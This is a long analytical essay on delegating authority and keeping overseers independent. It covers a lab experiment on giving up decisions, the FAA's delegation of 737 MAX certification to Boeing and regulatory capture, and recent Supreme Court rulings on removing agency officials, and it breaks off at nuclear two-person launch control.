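Two players faced 36 cards, one face up and 35 face down. The face-up card paid each player 10 points. One face-down card was best for the first player, another was best for the second, and the rest paid nothing. Each player got 40 points from their own best card and either 20 or 35 from the other player's, depending on the version. The first player began with the right to choose a card and could give it to the second before either of them searched. Each player could then buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and a higher chance cost more. The player without the right to choose could recommend a card. In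 the main experiment, they played ten rounds, with partners changing at random.

The players approved recommendations much as the theory predicts. First players who kept the right to decide but did not see the cards followed their partner's recommendation 94 per cent of the time. Those who saw the cards always chose the one that was best for themselves.

First players were much less willing to hand over the decision. When the partner's best card paid them 35 points, giving up the right to decide raised their expected earnings, so the theory predicted that all of them would do it. They did so only 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in another, where keeping control was costlier. Those who gave up the right earned about 30 per cent more in the first of these versions and 45 per cent more in the second.

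These comparisons need some care because the predicted gain from giving up control in the first version was less than one point, so ignoring it was not a serious mistake. Players also chose whether to give up the right, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their earnings. Fehr and colleagues partly dealt with both problems by asking first players how hard they expected their partners to search. Based on those expectations, 68 per cent of the decisions to keep control in the first version, and 92 per cent in the second, cost the player money, assuming that the player would have searched sensibly after giving it up. Inexperience did not fully explain these decisions, since players in a longer game with a larger reward for delegating still kept control in more than 40 per cent of the last 25 rounds.

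Fehr and colleagues think people dislike being overruled. Some first players gave up the right to choose, found the best card, and then saw their partner choose a different one. These players were less likely to delegate in the next round than players who had found nothing, although the partner's card paid both groups the same. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the overruled players regretted handing over a choice they could have made well themselves.

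Lack of authority also discouraged people more than the model predicts. Depending on the version, 30 to 50 per cent of the players without the right to choose did not search at all, although searching a little cost almost nothing. If engineers react similarly when their managers always have the last word, an organisation may miss warnings without knowing it.

A laboratory experiment can't show how often this happens in a space agency. The players earned about 35 dollars for an hour with strangers. They had no careers or customers to protect, and their choices put nobody's life at risk. A search revealed either everything or nothing, so they never had to argue over ambiguous evidence such as a sooty seal. The experiment is good evidence that some people value control for its own sake. It is much weaker evidence of how managers weigh control against a serious danger, which might make them keener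 to hand over the decision or more determined to keep it.

### What a safety officer needs besides a veto

A safety officer with a veto still needs to know when to use it. If the officer approves every launch unless they know of a reason not to, and they learn of only one dangerous fault in ten, the other nine will get through, however strong the veto is. The officer could instead block every launch that nobody has proved safe, but without the means to judge the proof, they would either stop many safe launches or approve whatever looked convincing.

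The officer therefore needs access to the people and data at the bottom of the organisation without going through managers. Aghion and Tirole's account of communication suggests this can work, because subordinates want a superior to be well informed when that superior is likely to choose as they would. Thiokol's engineers would have been glad to explain the seals to someone who could stop the launch. When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for delay after the conference, he was told that it was not his concern and that others would pass on his points as advice.

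Access is of little use without staff who have the time and skill to judge the evidence and order their own tests. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors check more urgent decisions less thoroughly and are more likely to approve them. By the evening of 27 January it was too late to run the tests that might have settled the argument about cold seals, but a well-staffed safety office could have asked for them months earlier. An officer responsible for too many projects will miss such chances. The same concern applies to the staffing of the OpenAI board committee that can stop a release.

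The programme that the officer may have to stop should not fund this work. According to Warwick, the board noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce had been cut by 40 per cent in the 1990s. A safety office funded by the programme would have had to compete with flights for the remaining money, which is a good reason for the board's insistence on funding from headquarters. Thiokol was in a worse position in 1986. Its managers had the experts, the data and an effective veto, but NASA, which wanted to launch, was also the customer for their boosters.

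## Aircraft certification: when overseers drift towards the overseen

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before anyone can sell the aircraft in the United States, but employees of the manufacturer do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA is the principal and these employees are its delegates, though the FAA is itself a delegate of Congress. The company under review pays these employees, whereas Thiokol at least worked for NASA, the agency it was advising.

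An overseer is captured when its decisions come to serve those it oversees. It drifts when its aims or standards gradually move away from the ones it exists to uphold. Either can happen without anyone taking a bribe, as the history of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner suggests.

### Why Boeing's staff check Boeing's aircraft

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains why the FAA delegates certification work. Aircraft have become so complex that the manufacturer's engineers know them best, and the FAA has few engineers of its own. To do all the work itself, it would have to hire and keep specialists in every system of every aircraft. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.

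The FAA used to delegate to individual engineers, whom it appointed and who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under a 2005 rule it began delegating to organisations, and Boeing received this status in 2009. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw them. Twenty-four of the office's staff were engineers, six of them senior. The representatives dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA had to answer.

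By law, a representative doing delegated work must act independently of the company. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old system, people knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked this check.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Heavy delegation coincided with an excellent safety record, as US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But many of the aircraft flying in those years had older designs, and crashes are so rare that standards could decline for a long time before anyone noticed.

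### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS but later handed those over too.

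Boeing's representatives knew several things about MCAS that the FAA's overseers did not. In 2013 one representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, and no specific rule required them to. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and found "no real requirement violation", and the FAA never heard about this either.

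In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, without telling the FAA office that oversaw the company. The FAA's test pilots knew, because the change affected their flights, but they didn't pass the news on. Another FAA office, which dealt with pilot training, didn't know about the redesign when it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Delegation therefore explains only part of the failure, since people at the FAA already had some of the missing information.

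FAA managers also overruled their own engineers. At least six specialists refused to accept the design of the MAX's rudder cable, which could be cut by fragments from an exploding engine. A panel of FAA engineers and managers agreed in January 2017 that the proposed way of showing compliance fell below the minimum standard, but the responsible managers approved the design anyway.

### Pressure on the delegated staff

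Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In its list of findings, the House Transportation Committee writes that the 39 per cent had "experienced" such pressure, which is a stronger claim.

The FAA later commissioned a survey of its own safety staff. More than half of the respondents from the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But 71 per cent of respondents across the safety organisation said their immediate manager supported safety, so the discontent was mainly with senior leaders. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and people with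 complaints may have been more likely to do so.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the verdict of "regulatory capture" is theirs, but other inquiries support much of the detail. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, according to Claims Journal (2020). An OIG audit the following year found that Boeing's system did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. That is more worrying than a breach would have been, because better enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

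### Boeing loses powers and regains them

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA a say in whom they choose as representatives. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the act also allows larger fines for unduly pressuring those representatives. Earlier penalties had been small. Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement covering thirteen enforcement cases, after earning more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations.

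The Act also set up an expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in 2024, concluded that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by separating the management of its representatives from its design engineers and business units. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and who would be laid off first.

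The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. The MCAS fault was in the design, so a final inspection of each aircraft would probably not have caught it. The FAA's inspections did not catch every production fault either. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out in flight from a 737 MAX 9 that was only a few months old. By then the FAA had been issuing the MAX certificates itself for more than four years. According to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, the accident led to a limit of 38 new MAX aircraft a month.

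The FAA then ran something close to an experiment, in which it and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025 (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it returned the power to issue them to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the regulator's trust as crucial to Boeing's plans to build more aircraft.

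Alternating the inspector is a much better test than a promise to improve. But Boeing badly wanted the power back and knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, so it had strong reasons to be careful. Similar findings could also mean that both sides overlooked the same faults.

The FAA now appears to do more of the certification work on new designs itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

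### How an overseer is won over

Rewards are the best-known cause of capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry can often obtain the regulation it wants because each company has a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses only a little. If a rule costs a million passengers a dollar each and gives one company a million dollars, the company will lobby for it and hardly any passenger will fight it. The industry can offer politicians votes and money in return for such rules. Companies can also help to write the rules. In 2012 an FAA official and a Boeing official co-chaired a committee on improving certification, and the FAA drew on the committee's recommendations when it expanded delegation.

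*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models how a company might win over the agency that inspects it. The agency can hide evidence that would cost the company money, but it can't invent any. Suppose an inspector finds a fault that would cost 100 to fix. The company would give up to 100 for silence, but it can't simply pay a public official. It has to offer something less direct, such as a job years later, which might be worth only 30 to the inspector. A reward of slightly more than 30 for reporting the fault would then keep the inspector honest.

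A company can more easily reward its own employee, through a pay rise or a safer place on the lay-off list. If hiding a fault saves the company 100, and a favour that costs the company 100 is worth 90 to the employee, the principal's reward for honesty has to exceed 90. The principal can lower the reward needed by making it likelier that somebody else will find the fault. If there is an even chance of that, the company expects to save only 50 by keeping the employee quiet, so it will offer a favour worth at most 45 to the employee.

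A regulator can come to depend on a company's information without receiving any favours from it. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, so it mostly saw what Boeing chose to show it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the MAX while real authority passed to Boeing. Even an entirely honest and strict regulator could have approved MCAS on the same documents. Overseers of AI developers face the same danger if they see only the test results that a developer selects.

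People who work together can also come to see a problem in the same way. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak called this cultural capture and argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know personally. The House Transportation Committee found that years of safe flying had encouraged both Boeing and the FAA to treat compliance with the rules as if it were safety. An engineer who equates the two will see no reason to report a dangerous feature that breaks no rule. Larger fines for pressuring engineers won't change that engineer's mind, because nobody has pressured them.

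A company that selects its own overseers may not need to influence them afterwards, because it can appoint honest people who already tend to agree with it. Surveys about pressure would not detect this bias, since people who share the company's views don't feel pushed. The FAA's survey included a similar complaint about the agency itself, that it chose managers for their willingness to follow their superiors. Rogoff recommended choosing central bankers for a known bias, but in aircraft certification the company makes the choice, and it wants a lenient delegate.

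### Does the hope of an industry job make regulators lenient?

The usual suspicion about the "revolving door" between regulators and industry is that officials go easy on their future employers. The evidence is mixed.

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They distinguished three attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. These attitudes did not reliably go together, so an inspector could sympathise with an overworked manager and still report a dirty ward. The study also found only weak support for the idea that moving between government and industry caused them. But this was a single study of a caring profession, and nursing homes have far less to offer an inspector than an aircraft manufacturer does.

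The prospect of a private job can even make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, across 284 accounting cases. On average, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who hoped for a good job at a law firm pursued cases more aggressively to show their skill. In some groups of cases, the results fitted the more familiar suspicion that lawyers do favours for future employers.

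Patent examiners seem to behave differently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. One likely reason for the difference is that a law firm defending companies wants a formidable former prosecutor, and can watch one at work in court, while a company applying for a patent wants the patent. Aircraft certification looks more like patent examination, because much of the work happens out of public view and the potential employer wants an approval.

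### What the remedies can do

A cooling-off period, which bars officials from joining the industry for a year or two after they leave, makes a promised job worth less. It also discourages experts from working for the regulator and removes the incentive that seems to have made the SEC's lawyers work harder. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) that commissioners in American states with such laws tended to have less expertise and serve shorter terms. A cooling-off period would have done little about MCAS, since Boeing's representatives already worked for the company.

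Rotating inspectors limits friendships and makes favours riskier, because the next inspector may find what the last one ignored. But new inspectors know less about the product, so they depend more on the company to explain it. This is a serious drawback when certifying an airliner that takes years to design, but much less so for routine checks of finished aircraft.

American banking provides good evidence on rotation and rival overseers, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers traced the difference partly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and found no sign that the revolving door explained it. State supervisors then reversed some of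 the downgrades, so a strict rival doesn't help much if a lenient one can undo its decisions. Rival overseers may work better when each can stop an unsafe product. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash without waiting for the FAA, which soon followed. But foreign authorities had originally accepted the aircraft too, and an extra reviewer adds little if it relies on the same incomplete documents.

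The most direct way to reduce a company's influence over its inspectors is to take away its power to choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgment about how pilots will react to a new system.

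*Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company and be able to bring a case if the regulator would not. A company would then have to win over both the group and the regulator. There is little firm evidence about how well this works. Companies could capture the group too, or the group could press for safety above everything else. Its members would also need enough expertise to understand what they were shown.

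In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and safety specialists objected to a planned reorganisation that would mean less direct oversight. They warned that expecting a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". The unions had their members' jobs to protect as well as the public. The FAA was free to disregard them, and went ahead with the reorganisation that July.

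## Independent agencies: whether delegated power can be taken back

A government that appoints a cautious central banker can usually dismiss or overrule that banker later. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, the economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegation only relocates the commitment problem. He was writing about contracts like Walsh's, which the government itself must enforce, but the objection applies to any delegate. People who didn't trust the government to keep inflation low must now trust it to leave the banker alone, and it will want to interfere just when it would otherwise have let inflation rise. Private bodies have the same problem. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days.

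### What a costly dismissal can achieve

The usual reply is that a government can make removing a delegate slow, public and embarrassing. In the central-bank example, with λ and k both 1 and no shocks, a government left to itself produces one point of inflation and gains no output from it. Suppose it appoints a banker who promises zero inflation, and everyone believes the promise. Once wages are set, the government could sack the banker and create half a point of surprise inflation, which would cut its loss from 1 to 0.5. If the sacking itself would add more than 0.5 to the government's loss, through lost votes or trouble with the courts, the government will keep the banker and inflation will stay at zero.

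If sacking costs less than that, people expect some inflation. But the more they expect, the less the government gains from a surprise. When expected inflation is πᵉ, the gain is (1 − πᵉ)²/2, so with a dismissal cost of c:

lowest believable inflation = 1 − √(2c)

In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997), Henrik Jensen analysed a government that can later revise its central banker's incentives but incurs a loss by doing so. He found that delegation then reduces the credibility problem but doesn't eliminate it. A loss of 0.125, for example, is only a quarter of what full protection requires, but it halves the inflation bias. McCallum's objection is therefore decisive only if the government loses nothing by taking the power back.

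Complete protection may not be ideal either. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann considered a government that can overrule its banker at a fixed cost. Overruling would be worth that cost only in a crisis, and the banker, who can see this coming, gives way just far enough to prevent it. In the example, a bad shock of −1 raises the government's gain from sacking a zero-inflation banker from 0.5 to 2. If sacking costs 1, the banker can keep the job by letting inflation rise to about 0.3. The drawback is that workers and firms will allow for such concessions when they sign contracts. Because the banker is never sacked in Lohmann's model, judging independence by the number of dismissals would make the banker seem completely independent.

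Canadian law is similar. The finance minister can overrule the Bank of Canada, but only by publishing a written directive that sets out the policy the bank must follow. No minister has ever issued one.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

American law relied instead on for-cause protection, which lets the President remove an official only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and this protection.

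The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts the history of the rule. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who had called the FTC "an instrument of oppression". Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and so was not part of the executive power that belongs to the President.

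Humphrey's estate won the case, but Humphrey never returned to his post. If back pay is the only penalty for an unlawful dismissal, a President can remove an inconvenient delegate by paying the lost salary. Even so, the ruling encouraged Congress to create many more independent agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied the ruling broadly to agencies run by a board or commission.

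In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. He also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

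On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could fire Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person. He reasoned that the President needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. He also argued that today's FTC plainly executes the law, since it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, sometimes for billions of dollars, under about 80 statutes. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

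Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to Ballotpedia, she relied on the Constitution's text and history, the long practice of Congress and presidents, and the Court's precedents to argue that Congress may limit the reasons for removing the heads of such commissions. She also argued that Congress considered independence centrally important when it set up these agencies. Roberts replied that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional. The Court had said so in 1983, when it struck down the legislative veto even though Congress and presidents had adopted nearly 300 such vetoes over 50 years.

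Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress has let these agencies write rules and decide disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps partly because it thought the President couldn't control them. Now that he can, he gains all of those powers at once. Anyone who delegates to a neutral, insulated body could likewise give it powers that they would never have given to the person who ends up controlling it.

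The ruling may also affect staff below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for the rules that protect many civil servants, though other precedents still uphold those rules. Protecting staff matters nearly as much to a safety agency as who runs it, because staff write the assessments that commissioners read.

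### What Cook settled

On the same day, the Court protected a different official, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) whose term runs to 2038. In August 2025 the head of a housing agency accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he wrote that he had fired her for cause. No President had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that she stay in office while her case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

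In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused the government's application by five votes to four. Because the case was still at an early stage, the justices had to decide only whether the government was likely to win. They ruled on the narrow ground that, before removing Cook, the President should have given her notice of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, all of which could be done in writing.

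The majority also rejected several arguments that would have made the protection nearly worthless. Courts can review whether a President had cause. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A judge can also keep a governor in office during the lawsuit, because if back pay were the only remedy, a President could remove her for years without a good reason. The majority added that the Fed's for-cause protection is constitutional.

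The Court did not decide whether Cook committed fraud or whether the alleged conduct would justify removing her. The record didn't include the mortgage documents. The Court also left the exact meaning of "cause" open and didn't rule on her claim that the Constitution itself entitled her to a hearing. Trump may try again to remove her if he gives her proper notice, and she could then challenge the new decision in court.

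The ruling therefore makes it harder to dismiss a governor by adding delay, publicity and the risk of losing in court. But a President who found serious evidence of misconduct could still use it to remove a governor whose votes he disliked.

### Justice Barrett's complaint

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority against Slaughter but dissented in Cook's case, writing that the two rulings were in "serious tension". Under *Slaughter*, an agency that enforces a law of Congress against private parties exercises executive power, and the President must control it, but the Fed regulates private banks. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also objected that the government had not challenged the Fed's protection, so nobody had properly argued the question.

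The majority answered that Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816 without giving the President full control of either. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second Bank's 25. The majority argued that the Fed continues the tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought the protection unconstitutional, replied that neither early bank officially set monetary policy or regulated other banks. The majority conceded that the Fed is more powerful than its predecessors, and noted that it wasn't allowing Congress to give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

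Barrett seems right that the history supports independence for monetary policy much better than for bank supervision. The White House had already separated the two in a February 2025 executive order. The order put independent agencies' major rules under presidential review and covered the Fed's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the matter at once, fearing that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies.

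The majority also quoted Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a bank whose directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". His reasoning is close to Kydland and Prescott's argument and would apply equally well to a regulator that must shut down a profitable but dangerous plant. But the Court's exception depends on the Fed's historical predecessors as well as its purpose. A new federal agency with the power to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI models would have no predecessor from 1791, and it would be enforcing a law against private parties. The President could probably dismiss its heads at will under the reasoning in *Slaughter*.

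### Why voters might want removable officials

People who favour expert regulators sometimes understate the case for letting an elected President remove officials. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". Voters can't dismiss a commissioner with a seven-year term, and if the President can't either, he can truthfully say that the commissioner's decisions weren't his.

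Experts also have to choose between competing values, such as cheaper electricity and a smaller chance of an accident, and their expertise doesn't establish how much each is worth to the public. Some of them also have little expertise. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey got his post after a failed Senate run, apparently more because of party loyalty than technical skill, and had close ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated. The rule that protected him from removal would also have protected a captured commissioner.

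An agency insulated from the President is still subject to politics. Kagan, who dissented in Slaughter's case, wrote in 2001 that such insulation tends to increase Congress's authority over an agency, and the majority quoted her. A committee chair who controls an agency's budget can pressure it with much less publicity than a President who fires someone.

These arguments are weaker when the reason for delegating is time inconsistency. Voters choose a President every four years on hundreds of questions at once, and the harm from loose money or lax safety may arrive after he has left office. An elected legislature that foresees this and limits the government's discretion is also acting democratically, provided a later legislature can remove the limits. Removability is easier to defend when the officials are mainly weighing values, or when the public has good reason to think they have become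 too cautious and has no other way to correct them.

### Nuclear safety after 2025

Critics make the same complaint about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear reactors. Congress created it in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and by law the President can remove them only for the same three reasons that applied at the FTC.

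In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden. Hanson said he was given no cause. A challenge to his dismissal would now be hard to win, since the NRC licenses and fines private companies, the kind of work the Court called executive.

A few weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order directing the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards, reorganise its staff and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In the order, he criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. Critics make the same charge against the FDA, and it may well be true. In 2024 Congress had also passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, directing the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily.

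The deadline and the dismissal are more worrying together than either would be alone. The FDA risked losing fees when it missed its deadlines, but a nuclear commissioner who wants more time to study a new reactor design now risks losing the job. A commissioner might still insist on taking that time, but doing so would require more courage than before. It will be hard to tell whether safety has suffered, because serious reactor accidents are even rarer than airliner crashes and a new reactor takes years to build.

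### Independence on paper and in practice

A for-cause removal rule can be useless if everyone ignores it, and an agency can be independent without one. Gorsuch notes that no statute formally protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from removal without cause, yet the commission had generally been independent in practice.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared law with practice in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, and counted how often each bank changed its governor. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had little relation to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina's governors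 had four-year terms by law, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

High turnover could result from inflation as well as cause it, since governments sack governors who fail. A governor may also last for decades by always doing what the finance minister wants. Lohmann's banker, who gives way before anyone threatens dismissal, would look independent by this measure too.

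More recent studies therefore look for political pressure itself. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks for signs of it. The politicians nearly always wanted looser policy, and they pressured banks with strong legal protection too. Such reports probably understate the pressure, since they leave out any that stays private.

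For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel studied private pressure by collecting archival records of personal contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Most such contacts are innocent, so he used President Nixon's well-documented campaign for easier money before the 1972 election to identify pressure in the data. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by about 8 per cent and does not raise output. The central-bank model also produces inflation without higher output. The size of the estimate depends heavily on one President and one decade, which also had an oil crisis. But Nixon applied this pressure without dismissing anyone, and while the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, had full legal protection.

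### Five ways to take the power back

A President or a legislature that wants to weaken an independent agency can dismiss its members, leave seats empty, reorganise it, cut its budget or change its mandate. The table ranks these methods by how much each can harm the agency's independence without anyone else's agreement, starting with the most harmful.

| Method | Who has to act | How soon it works | How visible it is |
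|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The President alone, at most agencies | At once | Very |
| Empty seats | The President or the Senate, by doing nothing | Months or years | Barely |
| Reorganisation | The agency's head, or the President by order | Months | Mostly to staff |
| Budget cuts | Congress, in the yearly budget | A year or more | Moderately |
| New mandate | Congress, by passing a law | Years | Very |

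The threat of dismissal also affects officials who keep their jobs. In Cook's case, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a governor who could be fired on a pretext would consider that risk when deciding "what to say and how to vote". A President may therefore need to fire only one member of a five-person commission to influence the other four.

Empty seats attract much less attention. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers who have lost their jobs, had too few members to decide cases from 2017 to 2022. How much vacancies matter depends on what happens when an agency does nothing. If the NRC couldn't vote, companies would have to wait for their licences, so the industry would want the seats filled. If an agency has to act to stop something dangerous, the companies it regulates may be happy for it to have no quorum. An AI regulator would be much harder to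 disable this way if developers needed its approval before releasing a model than if they could release one unless it objected.

Reorganisation can move real authority while leaving formal authority unchanged, as the FAA's unions feared in 2017. Budget cuts can do as much damage, but Congress usually has to agree to them, and a legislature can guard against them by giving the agency its own income. The Fed, for example, sets its own budget. A new mandate can change an agency more than any of the other methods, but if it requires a new law, it is also the most defensible way to overrule a delegate, because the change is public and a majority has to vote for it. The ranking assumes that Congress changes the mandate itself. When a President can rewrite an agency's priorities by executive order and dismiss anyone who resists, a new mandate is nearly as quick as a dismissal.

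At the Fed, where dismissal now requires a good reason and a hearing, appointments matter more. The seven governors have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a President who serves eight years can expect to choose four governors without dismissing anybody.

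## Nuclear weapons: requiring two people to agree

The delegates described so far can decide alone once appointed, so a principal who appoints the wrong person gets the wrong decisions. Another safeguard is to require two people to agree before anything happens. Armed forces use this method to control nuclear weapons.

### What the second officer prevents

Under two-person control, nobody can carry out a dangerous act alone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how this works for American land-based missiles. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers. When an order arrives, each crew checks the order's codes against a card from a locked safe. The order also contains the codes that unlock the missiles. The two officers then turn their keys at the same moment, which counts as one vote to launch. The missiles fire if two of the five crews vote to launch.

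The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the two demands behind the two-person requirement in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise.

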